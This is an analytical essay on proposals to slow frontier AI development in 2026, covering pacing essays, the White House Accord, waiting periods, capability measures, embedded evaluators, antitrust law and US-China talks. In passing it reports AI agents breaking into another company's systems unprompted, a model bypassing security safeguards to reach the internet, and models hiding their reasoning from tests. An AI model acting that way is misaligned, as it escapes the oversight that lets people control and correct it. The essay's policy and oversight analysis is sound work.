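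The weakest reading of the claim is that slowing down helps. This is probably true, but it doesn't justify putting slowing down ahead of everything else. Suppose a company expects to build a dangerous system in 24 months and has 100 people working on safety. A 12-month delay would add 1,200 person-months of safety work, but so would hiring another 50 people now. The delay is probably worth more than the 50 recruits, because good researchers are scarce and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Still, a company that says it can't slow down alone could at least hire more safety researchers.

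### Starting with transparency and accountability

Gebru and colleagues rejected the idea that the only choice was "how fast to run". They wanted regulation to start with harm that was already happening. Companies would have to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generated. The law would also stop them from exploiting the workers who label data and filter content.

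Transparency rules can start while companies are racing, and they help people whom a pause would not. Strict versions would also considerably slow the development of the most advanced models. If companies could train only on data they had fully documented, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* recommended, they would have to shrink their datasets or spend much longer preparing them. Supporters of a pause and supporters of transparency might therefore back some of the same laws.

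In their 2023 reply, Gebru and colleagues dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and thought that talk of them distracted from real harm. That part of the reply is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems without instructions to do so, and unreleased models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The danger from capable systems no longer depends on speculation about the distant future. But this does not weaken the case for protecting workers and artists. The Future of Life Institute said at the time that it cared about both kinds of harm, though its letter asked for a pause over only one.

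### Starting with someone who can say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a different first step, which is for every laboratory to say publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. "Nothing in this paper asks anyone to slow down", they write. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while this can still change the outcome.

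A press office would find it hard to meet their standard with general promises, because each answer must include a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. Each answer must also describe a power to stop the system and say whether anyone has used that power or tested it under independent observation. A company could publish all this on its own, without revealing how its models work. Later, a contract could give an independent supervisor the power to stop training runs above a set amount of compute, releases above a set level of capability, and agents that operate outside a closed test environment. Laws would eventually make these powers last.

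Rosenbacke and colleagues support this gradual approach with a list of fifty older institutions and practices, including football referees, quarantine and product recalls. They argue that almost all of these began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The list is suggestive, but most of its rules survived, so it can't show how many such first steps failed. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them a stake in the proposal.

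The power to say no would not have been enough at OpenAI. The on-call staff who received the June alert could have stopped the test but let it continue. They needed to understand what they were seeing, which is why the definition of control starts with detecting a problem. People can also leave powers unused for other reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

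Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan could also slow development. They accept that authority is useful only while people still have time to use it. They want each laboratory to commit in advance to a rule listing the checks it must finish before its next major step. If it misses them, the rule may require a pause. The rule would take effect only once enough laboratories had signed, because adopting it first would put a company at a disadvantage. They disagree with supporters of a slowdown mostly about the order, since they want to decide who can order a pause before anyone pauses. That order makes sense if companies have months to spare, but it is risky if the next model is the dangerous one.

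### What the extra time is for

Dario Amodei has changed his mind about whether a slowdown would be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

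This is a good argument about alignment research, but it overlooks other uses for a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute listed several that did not depend on stronger models, including new regulators, independent audits and rules on liability. Most of that work was still unfinished three years later. The EU's first technical standard for high-risk AI came out only in October 2026, and Illinois will not require independent audits of frontier developers until 2028. A six-month pause in 2023 would not have been long enough to finish the work, but officials would have started with much weaker models to regulate.

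Anthropic's commercial position is another reason to be cautious about the change of view. The company was one of the two leading developers by late 2026, and a slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep the leaders ahead. Amodei defends coordinated pacing partly on the grounds that it would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. He may still be right, and Anthropic would give up some growth too, but because it stands to benefit, other people should have a say in what the slowdown is for.

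In 2022, Grace considered whether developers who can delay for only a limited time might do best to wait, since safety research may work better on more advanced models. She thought the argument could go either way. Nobody knows in advance when the right time to delay will be, which weakens the case for waiting. At METR's latest rate, a developer that waits six months too long faces models with more than three times the time horizon it planned for. Grace is much more definite in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), where she writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping too much.

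People who want to slow down for safety also disagree about how long they need. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds to a second essay in which Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He expects that to take many years and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. If he is right, Amodei's extra year or two would improve the research without solving the problem, and developers would face the same decision again afterward.

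Without firm commitments, a slowdown would probably give more time to technical safety than to ethics. Most of the people who would direct the work are at the laboratories, and the recent incidents have given them urgent technical problems. Amodei explains at some length how a delay would help alignment, then adds that society also needs time for public deliberation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used its interruption to tighten security and monitoring. This was sensible, but it gave nobody outside the company more say over its models.

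Some of the time gained by slowing down might go to neither safety research nor policy. A company that can't use its chips to train a larger model would probably use many of them to serve customers, and its product teams would carry on as before. Grace argues that this need not matter much, because a year's delay gives eight billion people an extra year and only a tiny part of that time has to be useful. Public opinion or relations between governments might also improve during the delay. But very few of those people work on AI safety or can influence AI policy, and public opinion could also get worse.

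The surest way to get the work done is to make the end of the slowdown depend on it. A company can wait out a six-month pause without doing the work, but if the pause ends only when independent reviewers have finished their checks, the company has a reason to help them. The 2025 statement on superintelligence goes further by requiring public support as well as scientific agreement, so developers could not satisfy it with technical safety work alone. But people can interpret public support loosely. In the institute's own poll, only 5% of the Americans surveyed supported the current unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", though some of them may only have wanted more rules or had no opinion. A majority could also overlook the groups Gebru and colleagues had in mind, since most voters do not filter disturbing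 content for a living or face automated surveillance at a border.

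## What a slowdown would require, and how far the companies got in 2026

Reviewers can end a slowdown on the evidence only if the companies have agreed what the reviewers will look at and let them see it. A slowdown that binds several companies needs that and more:

1. a measure of how fast AI is improving
2. a trigger that starts the slowdown and an end point that lifts it
3. a way to verify that everyone has slowed down
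4. an agreement among rivals that competition law permits
5. some arrangement with other states, above all China

Between June and December 2026, the leading companies made proposals on all of these and delayed some of their own work. Each company chose its delays alone, and its rivals did not have to match them.

### From a petition to a delayed model

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement. In it, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The same month, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United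 States. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of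 the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He thought the industry might have to pace development so society had time to adapt to each new level of capability. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, went further and said survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

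On 12 September Amodei turned the idea into a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** At each frontier company, they check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
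3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators immediately, but made the other two steps depend on agreement with others. Altman replied that he agreed about pacing the frontier and would admit evaluators too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". By the end of the month, the heads of the four biggest laboratories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had endorsed a slower pace. This committed them to little, because nobody had yet said how much slower it should be, or for how long.

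OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outsider should also check it, and a board committee should oversee all three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

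The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The Accord covers safety controls but doesn't limit pace, so a company could pass every audit while developing models as fast as it can.

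Anthropic's position looked less clear in October, after its draft of a federal AI bill leaked. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei later conceded that the document should not have looked like a finished bill and that its clause overriding state laws was too broad.

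Then on 30 November both leading companies published essays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or outside bodies test models and audit companies.
- Embedded evaluators have employee-like access.
- Companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors.
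- Serious safety risks can delay or block a model.

Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that most states' rules could go further. On 7 December he repeated that Anthropic would support all five, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). The report, from a Chinese news site, also includes his admission about the leaked bill.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues both for "smarter AI" and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes that the limits should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman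 want the laboratories to agree on these limits. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about limits that evolve, because whoever sets them can always raise them. The demand for safeguards is more substantial, provided that someone other than the developer judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

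### What the companies actually did

Much of this was talk about what companies or governments might do later. The table separates that talk from what Anthropic and OpenAI had done by early December.

| | Done | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Put off pre-training its next models; held back the general release of new frontier models; moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security; started work with embedded evaluators | To start pre-training in January at the earliest; a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research; support for a law on the five principles |
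| OpenAI | Paused some training after the July incident; delayed Astra in August and the training of its strongest models in September; started a pilot with embedded evaluators | Evolving limits on superintelligence; safeguards before each capability threshold |

The delays deserve the most weight because a company gives something up when it delays. Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a little under half the lead that Raschka measured over the best open-weight model. OpenAI's delays all followed trouble with its own models, but Anthropic said no incident had caused its delay. Anthropic is using the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve the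 model's alignment, and will wait longer if the work has not gone well enough by January.

More than 100 additional technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the people who led capability research. This may slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because a postponed training run eventually starts, but capability research permanently loses any senior researcher who stays in safety work.

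Still, most of a company's work continues when it delays one training run, and holding back releases slows research even less. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or they may have valued the caution, and one morning's share price isn't enough to tell which.

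The rest of the industry did not follow either. Constantin points out that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited the leap in its latest Gemini model to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

### What a 14-day wait does

After Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Its next pre-training run has been put off until January, so the rule may get little use before 2027. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites.

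METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so a 14-day wait is 13% of it. If a company trains one such model per doubling and all progress stops during the wait, the doubling time rises to 4.1 months, and time horizons grow a little under eightfold in a year instead of about tenfold.

But progress does not stop, because human researchers carry on. METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up. If that is right, removing all of AI's help would cut progress from 2 times the historical rate to about 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. In general, if each wait lasts w days and stops a share s of progress, the doubling time grows by w × s days.

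| Length of wait | Doubling time if all progress stops | Doubling time if only AI's help stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 14 days | 4.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 60 days | 5.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 90 days | 6.6 months | 4.8 months |

Even the figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because the wait applies only to the newest model. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. They can also spend the two weeks planning experiments for the new model and start them all on the fifteenth day. A company that trained several frontier models per doubling would have to wait more often, which would raise the figures, though it could try to argue that some of those models do not advance the frontier.

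So the wait does little to slow development, but it may be useful for inspection. For two weeks, staff and embedded evaluators can examine a model before it influences its successor. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they notice problems. In the Hugging Face case, about eight weeks passed between the first signs and OpenAI's understanding of them. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then, and a 60-day wait just after.

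### Measuring the pace

Compute is the easiest thing to limit, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts. Outsiders can roughly check that number from the number of chips and the electricity they draw. The EU, California and New York already use compute to decide which developers their rules cover, and a government could use the same measure to set a cap.

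A cap on training compute works well while models improve mainly because each pre-training run is larger than the last. It is less effective when progress has other sources, such as better methods that get more out of the same number of operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 operations will in two years allow a model that would need 9 × 10^26 today. The threefold figure is only an assumption, but the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell about tenfold in two years, partly because chips also got cheaper.

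Reinforcement learning is another source of improvement that a threshold on training compute can miss. A law can count its operations along with those of pre-training, but a company may spread them over many runs on several versions of a model and then dispute which ones belong together. A finished model can also do better with more computing time per answer or better software tools, and a cap on training limits neither. Recursive self-improvement makes a cap still less effective, since AI systems that do research can find more efficient methods without any single large run. A threshold remains a fair way to decide whom a rule covers. To use it as a limit on speed, officials would have to lower it regularly, and they would need to know how fast methods were improving to decide by how much.

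Limiting capability directly avoids this problem. A government could say, for example, that a company's best model may not double its time horizon in less than seven months. METR's time horizons are better suited to limiting the rate of progress than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler found it plausible that they are systematically off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the latest rate, so a ceiling of 100 hours might take effect four months too early or too late. Much of that error would cancel out in a comparison of two models that METR measured on the same tasks, but METR would need ever longer tasks to measure stronger models.

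OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, according to Downes. Perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct fragment an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate it easily and precisely, but it has a similar weakness to compute as a measure. Pre-training improves prediction, while reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Comparing two models also requires using the same text, divided into fragments in the same way, and a model that saw the text in training will look better than it is.

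Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most practical step so far by starting to share data on how fast their models improve. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they disagree about how to measure the pace and about when to slow down. Each company will presumably prefer the measure that lets it keep developing its own models for longer. Any capability measure also becomes harder to trust once a company's permission to train depends on it. The developer would then have a reason to want low scores, and could get them by testing its model with poor tools or little computing time.

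### What starts a slowdown and what ends it

Anthropic's June essay held that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges both. The most developed scheme comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose proposal Felstead describes. It ties each pause to a test:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
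3. Other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Sharing test results makes it more likely that somebody catches a danger. If a test finds a dangerous capability half the time and five laboratories test similar models independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 97%. Sharing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five stops everybody for no reason. Both figures would be lower in practice because real tests share methods and blind spots, but a scheme that rarely misses a danger will probably cause some needless pauses.

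The scheme is weakest where a developer judges its own test. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. After the Hugging Face incident, several outside experts told Fortune that the company might have crossed that line. Nolan reports that by the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did interrupt some of its work, but it decided for itself how much and for how long. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness in how it ends, since Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied with its own progress.

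A failed test also delays the developer that ran it and, under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, its rivals, so they have reason to dispute the finding. If models can hide their reasoning, as employees of both companies told Axios in November, passing a test is even weaker evidence of safety. These problems are reasons to have an outside judge with legal powers. Anthropic acknowledged in June that no institution yet has the authority and skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

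The American government has come closest to imposing a slowdown, though by improvisation. Over the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes this as a period of few rules and little transparency. These actions show that a government can stop a release quickly without a new law. They are a poor model for a slowdown, because companies could not tell in advance what would trigger a suspension or lift it, and because the government restricted access to finished models without limiting research.

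### Checking that rivals have slowed down

The evidence a verifier needs depends on which activity has slowed. A large pre-training run needs so many chips that an inspector could look for it in data centres, in power use or in the records of companies that rent out chips. A promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait is much harder to check, because from outside, a new model helping with safety research looks the same as one helping to build its successor. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to see the company's logs and know what its staff are working on.

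Amodei therefore regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Evaluators with employee-like access could read the logs, ask researchers what they were doing and notice if a supposedly idle model was busy. The same organisation could work in several companies. METR is already in OpenAI's pilot, and Amodei names it as an example of the kind of evaluator he wants. If METR told each company only that the others were keeping their commitments, it could reassure them without passing on any secrets.

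Frequent checks limit how far a company can get ahead by cheating. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that secretly carried on for 30 days while the others stopped would finish with a time horizon about 21% longer than theirs. After 90 days, it would be about 77% longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a period of hidden progress can undermine a shared safe pace. Evaluators who report every few weeks would greatly shorten that period.

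Unlike bank supervisors, who work for the state and whom a bank cannot dismiss, embedded evaluators depend on the company's invitation. The company can also limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed. If laboratories rely on one another's evaluators, they will need some guarantee that a company cannot cut short an inspection just when it matters. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators into law would provide that guarantee if the law also protected what they report.

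### Why competition law gets in the way

If the laboratories settled the measure, the trigger and the checks, and signed an agreement to pause, they might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. The standard examples are price-fixing and agreements to limit output. If two oil companies agree to pump less, customers pay more. A pause has much the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

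Even a judge who applied the rule of reason might reject safety as a defence. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not decide otherwise. AI companies could answer that most people at risk from a catastrophe are not their customers and have no say in the market. Felstead thinks a court might listen to this argument, at least for pauses that follow a failed test under outside monitoring.

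The risk depends on how the pause works:

| Design | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each laboratory signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still cuts another's output | Depends on every important rival hiring the auditor |
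| The laboratories sign a formal pausing agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se | A court could strike it down |
| A statute orders developers to stop at a set threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating help make a pause hold, but they are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors, which could expose the companies to antitrust claims. This helps explain why the companies' delays in 2026 were unilateral. Anthropic and OpenAI could each announce a delay, and even praise the other's, without having agreed to anything.

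A company's lawyers would have to consider that a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages, that class actions often follow, and that the litigation can take years whatever the verdict. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny alone may deter cooperation that would clearly benefit the public. That fear extends to milder forms of cooperation, such as joint safety testing and pooled resources.

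Some forms of government approval would help more than others. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could describe the kinds of pause that the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. Laboratories would then know what federal enforcers were likely to do, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A president's approval would help less, because neither a speech nor the White House Accord changes the statute. The Accord's regular meetings on safety standards are probably safe enough under antitrust law, but a meeting that ended with a shared limit on training might not be.

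Only Congress can remove the antitrust problem completely. It could write a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with conditions to keep them from covering for ordinary collusion, or it could impose the slowdown itself, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. If the law made every frontier developer wait 60 days, none would need a promise from the others. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, and American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. But the agreement most likely to survive in court depends on Congress, which has so far passed no law on frontier models.

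### What the United States and China agreed

An American law would bind the leading companies, but not the Chinese developers a few months behind them. Given the lag Raschka measured, if American companies made no progress for three months and Chinese ones continued, the best open-weight model would roughly catch up with the best public closed model. A short pause doesn't require China's participation, but a slowdown of years probably does, or at least few American politicians would accept one without it.

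A treaty would cap the size of training runs, restrict the most dangerous research, and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and inspecting what they are used for. Chips are relatively easy to inspect because they are expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a great deal of power. Research is harder to inspect because a team that finds a more efficient method may need only a few chips and leaves little for an inspector to see. Compute caps have this problem within one country too, but it is harder to solve between two, since neither government is likely to give the other's evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

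Amodei wants talks with China, and he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. These aims conflict to some extent, since China has less reason to accept a limit while the United States is trying to keep it behind. Defenders of the controls can reply that the controls also give the United States something to bargain with.

The talks in 2026 fell far short of a treaty. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay and called it a hotline. It could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, a real danger after the events of July. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and it does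 not limit what either side builds.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

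An unwritten promise about weapons is hard to enforce because the two sides can remember it differently and officials have no text to apply. It also covers how armies use AI, not how fast companies improve it. The incident channel is more likely to lead to a limit on the pace of development. To use it, officials in both countries have to decide what counts as an AI incident and who must report one, and they would need the same definitions to agree on a trigger for slowing down.

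## Objections to slowing down, and the replies

The incident channel leaves the United States and China free to race. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese companies may take the lead and build the dangerous models anyway.

### Rivals who carry on

Dario Amodei accepts this objection when it comes to a pause. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause unless China joined in, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also wrote that if a pause were truly global and verifiable, "then yes, we should do it", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). But he thought such a pause was very unlikely to happen, and even less likely to last. Anthropic had set a similar condition in June, as CNA's *Anthropic calls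 for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported.

A week before his December remarks, Amodei had called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A pause that bound China would remove that reason, so he may not have changed his mind.

Amodei thinks a looser mutual slowdown, without a treaty, is more realistic. Democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, and China would limit its own development because advanced AI could threaten the Communist Party. This would work only if Chinese leaders feared the technology more than falling behind. Asked about his remarks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a global framework "based on broad consensus", which neither accepts a pause nor rules one out.

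Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, doubts that any state or treaty could contain frontier development. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) gives three reasons. First, compliance would be hard to verify. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants, rare materials and tests that inspectors or satellites can detect, while AI developers use commercial chips and published methods, and can copy a finished model in seconds. Second, states break agreements that become burdensome, as decades of missed climate targets suggest, and AI's military value makes cheating more tempting. Third, a limit on AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields, so oncologists and farmers would oppose it along with the industry.

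Koonin concludes that rules slowing only Western developers would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He wants the United States to stay ahead, strengthen its defences against AI attacks, and seek narrow agreements on uses like designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems.

Koonin's argument about verification is stronger for small models than for frontier models. His example is training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented cloud computers, which from outside looks like weather forecasting. A frontier run needs far more chips, and few companies own enough. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, therefore treats scarce chips and data centres as real leverage for governments. Someone at home can run or adapt a downloaded model but can't train the next frontier model. Koonin would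 be right if most future progress came from better methods that needed few chips.

How fast the followers would move without a leader to follow also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. This implies that the rival moves at one-third to two-thirds of the leader's speed. The best open-weight model lags by three months, which suggests that followers could catch up much sooner, though any laboratory that trains its systems on Claude's answers would have less to copy if Claude stopped improving.

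How long the United States could safely slow down alone therefore depends on how fast its followers can advance on their own. Export controls affect that speed, and nobody outside China knows it well.

### Whether voluntary pauses have held

In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories held off until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on precautions. Grace notes that research then resumed under guidelines that prohibited some experiments. So competitors can stop for seven months without a treaty or a police force.

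The biologists had several advantages over AI companies. They knew exactly which experiments to avoid, and their pause had a natural end. They competed mainly for discoveries and reputation, and anyone who cheated could hardly claim credit without publishing the forbidden work. An AI company can profit from a secret model without ever explaining how it was made. EconoTimes warns that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientific rivals can. Its example is Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

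Restraint has lasted longer in human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Grace points out that countries barely pursue these technologies, although they have no explicit agreement and might gain a competitive advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there, so it will evidently enforce limits on a technology without first getting a promise from the United States. But governments have little to gain from cloning in the next few years, while frontier AI already offers them money and military power.

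The AI industry's record on pauses is mixed. No laboratory stopped when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and the delays of 2026 lasted weeks and applied only to the company that chose them. These cases favour short pauses that specify what must stop and when the pause ends. None of them shows that commercial rivals would keep to a voluntary pause for years.

### A slowdown that protects the leaders

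Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, believes that Amodei means what he says but still doesn't want him in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. He wrote in September that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the sale, and Anthropic went public on 19 November.

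Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors are backed by government penalties, and Karpf thinks an evaluator without that backing is closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's employees will eventually apply to join them, and one who earns the same will probably be paid by people with a stake in the company.

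Other critics suspect that the leading laboratories have commercial reasons for wanting to slow down. EconoTimes suggests that a slowdown could delay stricter laws, burden smaller rivals with expensive standards, and let the leading laboratories recoup their spending. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the safety concern is real but convenient, because the rapid improvement of models has created business problems that a slower pace would ease. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, notes that a race to spend billions on ever bigger models may not be a good sales pitch.

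METR's latest figures show progress speeding up, which is evidence against the suspicion, raised by EconoTimes, that companies could use a pause to excuse a plateau in their models' performance. The other suspicions are harder to test, because a company that was both worried and greedy would behave the same way as one that was only greedy.

Karpf is also a little unfair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei wants a law that requires evaluators at every frontier company, which would provide the legal force that Karpf finds missing. The same law could charge the companies a fee to pay the evaluators and let a public body set the salaries.

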